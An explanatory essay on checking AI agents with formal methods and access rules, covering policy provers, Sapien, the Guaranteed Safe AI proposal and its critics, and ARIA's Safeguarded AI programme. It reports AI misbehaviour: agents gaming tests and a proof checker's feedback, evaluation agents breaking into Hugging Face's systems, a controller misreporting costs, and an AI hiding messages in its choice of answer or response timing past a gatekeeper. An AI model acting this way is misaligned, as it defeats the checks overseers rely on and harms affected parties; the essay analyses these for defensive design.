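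Google gives an example of that as well. A rule allows ports 80 and 443, but only on production systems, and an AI agent rewrites it more compactly:

```
original:    (production and port = 80) or (production and port = 443)
rewritten:    production and port = 80  or  port = 443
```

CEL evaluates "and" before "or", so the rewritten rule allows port 443 everywhere. The two versions agree on every production request and differ outside production only when the port is 443. The prover compares them on all inputs and returns that case. Checking all inputs is useful when an agent writes the rule and can see the tests, because the agent may fit the rule to the tests, as coding agents do with programs.

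Engineers can also state an invariant for a whole policy. In Google's example, the policy must refuse any request that has no approval and does not come from an administrator. The prover finds that one clause admits privileged programs to production without checking for approval or administrator status. The framework reports "inconclusive" if a possible violation depends on a custom function that the prover has no description of, and it searches deeply nested data only to a set depth.

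The engineer cannot use the prover to decide what to do about port 81. The company may want to allow the request, block it or send it to a person, and a prover could verify a policy for any of these choices. Comparing two versions of a policy has the same limit, because a new version that accurately reproduces a bad rule will pass the check.

According to *SymCert*, Amazon's policy language Cedar has a formally verified engine for deciding whether to authorise a request. Amazon's developers model and verify the core functions in Lean, write the production version in Rust, and run both on large numbers of random inputs to look for differences. The proof therefore covers the Lean model, and the tests check whether the Rust code behaves the same way.

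### Access and purpose

Most of these rules concern access, meaning who may use which tool, on which records and after which earlier steps. Code can check a rule such as "Refund an order only if it belongs to this customer" against the order database. It can't do the same for "Refund an order only if that is a fair way to settle the complaint", which is a rule about purpose, because no field in the database records whether a refund is fair. Reddy and colleagues limit their claims to rules that code can check from the proposed call and the current database state.

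An agent can stay within its permissions and still defeat the purpose of its task. The bank-transfer rule allows transfers to family members, so an agent could send the user's son $10,000 instead of $100. A developer could add a rule that the amount must match the request, but a coding agent may be able to game its tests using only its permission to edit the program. Rules on tool calls also don't restrict what an agent tells people. When Sankar and colleagues tested a guard in customer service and travel, attacks that did harm through the agent's reply still succeeded in 30.2 percent of episodes, compared with 41.0 percent without the guard.

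Some harms are hard to prevent with access rules because they depend on facts that nobody has connected. *SEAM* (2026) builds tasks in which the user's request and every screen the agent sees are harmless, but the action would harm the person it is for. In a hypothetical example, an assistant orders a cake for a guest. One page mentions the guest's nut allergy, and another lists almonds among the ingredients. The assistant has permission to read both pages and place the order. Someone could write a rule about allergies, but it would not cover a guest who can't climb the stairs to a restaurant.

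*Sapien* (2026) tries to base the rules on the user's intent. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the request and the tool descriptions, then writes a policy for that task alone. For a request to summarise the week's email, the policy might permit reading messages but not sending or deleting them. This limits the damage an agent can do, but the policy still controls only access, so an agent could write a misleading summary using only permitted calls. The model that writes the policy may also misread the request.

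Agents may also pursue something other than the task. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how they were scored. Access rules have an advantage against unexpected aims, because a rule that forbids contact with outside systems applies whatever the agent's reason. The rule protects those systems only if every route to them passes through the check that enforces it, which is part of the trusted base.

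When a call's purpose matters and no rule captures it, a program can ask a person for approval, as the bank-transfer rule does. Sapien returns refusals to the agent instead, because asking the user shifts the work of enforcement to the user. Asking is practical for an occasional large payment, but a user who must approve hundreds of calls will have little time to consider the purpose of each.

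## The proposal to prove AI systems safe against a model of the world

Permission rules restrict which tools an agent may use, but most of them do not cover what happens in the outside world afterwards. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and 15 co-authors propose to cover this by proof. Their "guaranteed safe AI" has three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings
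- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that others can check

For a system that balances an electricity grid, the world model would describe how generators, power lines and demand respond to the system's commands, and the specification might forbid overloaded lines. Without a world model, a verifier could prove facts about the commands but not about their effects on the lines.

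Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues want proof that AI systems are safe because testers can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, but users got around its safety measures within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the rate is now below 0.4 percent per decade. They attribute the drop to better theory.

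Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, writes out an example of a specification. In plain words, it is:

```
for a course of events drawn at random from the world model:

P( somebody is harmed if the AI acts
   but would not be harmed if it did nothing )   <   1/10,000
```

An AI that never acted would satisfy this specification, so designers have to specify usefulness separately. Comparing the AI with doing nothing avoids counting harm it had no part in, but it also creates a loophole. Suppose a hospital would lose power if the grid controller did nothing. A controller that cut off that hospital to save money would still meet the specification, because the same patients would have been harmed anyway. Designers could compare the AI with a competent human operator instead, but they would first have to notice the problem.

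### How the risk grows when the model is wrong

The limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to events in the model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a simple way to estimate what it means in reality. Suppose the system takes n steps, and at each step the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong. If the proof shows that the system is always safe according to the model, the real chance that it stays safe is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the proof instead allows a small probability of harm δ, the two risks add up:

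```
real risk  ≤  δ + 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ
```

With δ at 1 in 10,000 and a run of 1,000 steps, the results are:

| Chance that the model is wrong at each step | Upper limit on the real risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.11% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% |

Even if the model is wrong only once in a million steps, its errors add ten times as much to the limit as the risk in the proof does, so a tighter proof would hardly lower the limit.

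The real risk may be well below these limits, since many errors in a model do no harm. But people can't prove the value of ε, so they have to estimate it by observation. ε also depends on how the AI chooses its actions, because a controller that searches for the best predicted result may select the rare actions that the model wrongly predicts will turn out well.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues suggest approving the system only for short periods. With ε at 1 in 100,000, the limit for a run of 10 steps is about 0.02 percent. But a hundred such runs add up to 1,000 steps, so shorter periods reduce the total risk only if people use the breaks to correct the model or stop the system. The researchers also recommend a monitor that compares observations with the model and switches to a trustworthy backup system when they don't match.

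### The claim that proof is the only path

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) made the stronger claim that proof is the only way to guarantee human control of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. They argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible, and that a small, simple program can check even a very long proof.

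Tegmark and Omohundro's plan relies on *proof-carrying code*, software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification, and on hardware that runs only such code. "Provable contracts" would extend smart contracts to devices such as drones, robots and DNA synthesisers. Secure hardware would check each action against a formal rule before the device could act. Further rules would determine who may change the rules, for example by a vote. Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect most of the deployed software to consist of neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Instead, AI would discover useful methods and rewrite them as ordinary code with proofs.

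If "guarantee" means a mathematical proof, then almost by definition only proof can guarantee safety. It is harder to determine how much the theorem covers. Tegmark and Omohundro think it is quite easy to specify that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials, but a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials. Smart contracts are also a worrying precedent, because Ethereum executed the DAO's code exactly as written.

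Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which is more cautious. It says there may be other ways to get a quantitative guarantee, such as extracting an understandable set of rules from a trained network and verifying those, and it recommends combining proof with testing.

### Whether a model can be good enough

Nora Ammann, another of the paper's authors, answers its critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Many of the objections she quotes come from Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Dickson cites the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers had verified that the landing software would run as designed, but they had no proof about the landing itself, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the program. Dickson adds that a proof about the physical world would need very detailed data about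 its initial state.

Ammann replies that a model can be vague as long as it isn't wrong. A prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct even if nobody knows the exact temperature. She wants a *sound overapproximation*, a model that allows everything the real system might do and possibly more. For example, the model can include a range of possible human behaviour, and the verifier then has to prove the AI system safe for all of it.

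RSS treats the braking of the car in front this way, and the same trade-off applies here. If the range is too wide, the verifier may not be able to approve any useful action, and if it is too narrow, the proof doesn't cover what happens.

Ammann's examples give only partial support. One is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The simulation represented the soft rubber on the bat with three extra springs, and this was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. But Ammann notes that nobody has proved a limit on the simulation's error, so the example shows that a simple model can be useful without showing that it is sound.

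Ammann's other example is a test for whether a virus can infect people. The verifier would examine every pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells, and check whether the virus could use that pairing to enter the cell. This is a much smaller task than simulating a whole human body, but it still requires reliable predictions for every pair. The test would also reject some helpful gene therapies, a drawback she accepts. It would miss a DNA sequence that codes for a poison, which can do harm without infecting anyone.

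In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues that the proposal only moves the problem, because a developer who has a proof must still convince people that the world model is accurate. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that time asking directly which threats are worrying and why. He isn't hostile to formal verification, since he maintains a popular software-testing tool that can also use a prover.

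Ammann answers that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit so others can examine them. This is a limited advantage, since the A320's braking conditions were also explicit and it still took the Warsaw accident to show which assumption was wrong.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also replies that if an AI system can reliably carry out a complicated plan to harm humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because the AI system needs to understand only one route to harm, while a model that supports a guarantee has to cover every route.

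### Gatekeepers, hidden messages and real machines

Hatfield-Dodds also points out that even a small language model contains billions of numbers, far too many for current provers to handle. Ammann and Omohundro largely agree with him about large models. They propose putting a *gatekeeper* between the AI and the world. The AI submits a proposed action with a proof that the action meets the specification, and the gatekeeper allows the action only if the proof is correct. As with a shield, nobody has to understand how the AI came up with the action.

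Hatfield-Dodds and Omohundro disagree more about DNA. Hatfield-Dodds thinks microbiology would need something like a thousand years of progress before synthesis machines could meet a requirement to prove DNA safe for humans. Omohundro replied, in a comment on Ammann's post, that he and Tegmark had never wanted a machine to decide which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show that the machine cannot make anything else. That is far more feasible, but narrower than what Tegmark and Omohundro imagined in 2023, which was AI that would produce only designs "provably safe for humans". With a list, safety depends on the board's judgement, and researchers can't make a new sequence until the board has approved it.

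Omohundro also argues that a complex system without a proof is very likely to be unsafe, because powerful AI will find and exploit the system's faults. That is a good reason to want a proof, but not evidence that anyone can produce one.

An AI might also hide a message or a harmful effect in an answer that meets the specification. If 1,024 answers are acceptable, its choice among them can carry 10 bits. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only acceptable one as well. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. This suits a task like sorting numbers, but most practical tasks have many good answers, so designers would have to add rules until only one remained. A commenter on her post notes that the AI could still send signals through the time it takes to answer.

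Dickson also points out that a customer who receives a machine and a proof cannot easily tell whether the proof describes that particular machine, which might contain a manufacturing defect or a backdoor. Ammann proposes using cryptography to tie each proof to a specific system, along with tamper-resistant hardware. A digital signature can show that a device has the verified software, but not that its circuits match their description, so somebody would still have to inspect the hardware or trust its maker.

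In a reply to Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds called the proposal "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. He complained that its supporters talk about simple, well-understood systems when they argue that it is feasible, and about powerful AI when they argue that it is important. This is a fair criticism, because success with simple systems is little evidence that the proposal would work for powerful AI. He is less convincing when he says that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real, because the guarantee depends on the model of the world being right, and a monitor can reveal when it isn't.

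Dickson expects AI to help with proofs but not to help soon enough with models and specifications, which he considers harder. AlphaProof Code has since given some support to both predictions. Agents proved the theorems about Signal, and people put most of their effort into deciding what to prove.

### Why undecidability does not settle the matter

A well-known result in computer science might seem to rule out the whole project. *Rice's theorem* states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. The reason is fairly simple. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever do harm. Someone could take any program P and write a new one:

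```
program Q:
    run P with its outputs disconnected
    then do something harmful
```

Q does harm only if P finishes, so the checker could determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

But a gatekeeper can reject every program that comes without a proof, including some safe ones, so it doesn't have to decide whether each program is safe. Checking a finished proof is a mechanical task that always ends. Developers can also choose designs that are easy to verify, such as a loop that counts down from 10 instead of one that waits for an unpredictable event. The developers of seL4 and CompCert proved properties that no algorithm could decide for programs in general, because each team needed a proof for only one program.

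The practical difficulty is greater. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues that even if someone built a safe AI system, no one could prove it safe. It quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that such a proof is possible except for an imaginary design that needs an infeasible amount of computing. He adds that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Rice's theorem doesn't settle these doubts, which are about the size of the system and the accuracy of the model. With a gatekeeper, no one has to prove anything about the whole AI, but the proof about each action could still be too hard to find.

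### Preventing a few harms instead of specifying all values

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* considers specifications ranging from a few hand-written safety properties to a complete account of everything people might want in every situation. Buterin's warning that any list of human values will miss a corner case is a strong objection to the complete account, but a much weaker one to a rule that a DNA synthesiser must not make certain pathogens or that an AI chip must work only in a certain place.

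Ammann says the proposal is mainly about rules of this kind. Designers decide which states the system must never enter, and define success at the task separately. They can further narrow what has to be proved with a design called *black-box simplex*, in which an advanced controller normally runs the system and a simple backup controller can take over. The verifier only has to show that, for the next couple of steps, the backup could still bring the system back to safety, not that the advanced controller will always be safe. If it can't show this, the backup takes over immediately.

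The narrower aim answers some of the objections better than others:

| Objection | With the narrower aim |
|---|---|
| Nobody can write down everything people value | Mostly answered, because nobody has to |
| The model may not match the world | Remains, although the model needs to cover only what could lead to the listed harms |
| The machine may differ from the one in the proof | Remains |
| Human psychology is too hard to model | Remains wherever the AI can influence people |
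| Less restricted AI will be more useful | Remains, and may get worse as more tasks fall outside the guarantee |

Ammann accepts that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, because language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. She considers electricity grids and supply chains more promising. A commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work would be left if developers used powerful AI only where they could verify the results. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that restricting AI to safe tools would last, since anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and taking that action.

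Like a shield, the narrower aim still allows much specification gaming. A grid controller could keep every line within its limits and still raise its performance score by misreporting costs.

### ARIA's test of the idea

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding a practical test. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. Dalrymple was its first director, and his original plan was to build a gatekeeper in four steps:

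```
1. AI models help experts write a world model and a safety specification,
   and people review every change
2. developers train an AI system that is designed to be easy to verify
3. AI models search for a proof that the system's risk stays below the
   limit for every plausible starting condition
4. a verified program checks the proof, and only then may anyone
   deploy the system
```

He wanted such a system to outperform existing operations in at least one demonstration, for example in balancing a grid or planning clinical trials. Beyond that, he hoped governments and companies would agree to use the most advanced AI only inside safeguards of this kind until they had reduced the danger from uncontrolled AI. He thought agreement was possible if this took less than 15 years and still produced more than 5 percent of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

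In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have funded a team to develop the specialised AI. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He thought many of the abilities he had planned to fund would soon appear anyway, and that he would probably not have selected any of the applicants. ARIA moved the £18 million to its work on software tools.

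ARIA later also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, in favour of cybersecurity. The original plan had allowed for the possibility that developers would not openly release AI with dangerous uses, which ARIA now considers false. Dalrymple became an adviser and Ammann took over as director. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the revised plan from May, adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient to attacks and accidents. It is building open-source tools that many AI agents can use to write software and prove it correct. One early idea was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly rely on internet connections instead of dedicated wires.

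The stated reasons for the change do not include a failure of the original method. But the change postpones the test that would have done most to settle the dispute, which was whether a trained controller with a proven limit on physical harm could outperform unverified competitors. Hatfield-Dodds had asked for this kind of demonstration. Verifying a firewall mostly requires a model of computers and networks, and seL4 had already shown that proof can work there. Success would still be valuable, partly because better security makes powerful AI models harder to steal, but it would be weak evidence that anyone can model a power grid or a human body well enough for such proofs.

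The revised plan also puts more emphasis on specifications. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the proofs, people will mainly have to trust the specifications and assumptions, so she is funding tools that show people edge cases and hidden assumptions before they approve a specification. Tan's model gamed a proof checker's feedback by exploiting weak specifications, although Dalrymple had argued that such feedback is much harder for an AI to game than test results.

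By June 2026, ARIA had reported mostly preparatory results. One team had interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and begun to develop and test tools with companies. A funding call that closed on 1 July invited teams to identify security-critical systems they could now verify, and offered money both to build such systems and to attack them. The attacks could be especially informative because they can expose false assumptions in a proof. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and Ammann expects to keep reassessing how far its methods can extend beyond cybersecurity.
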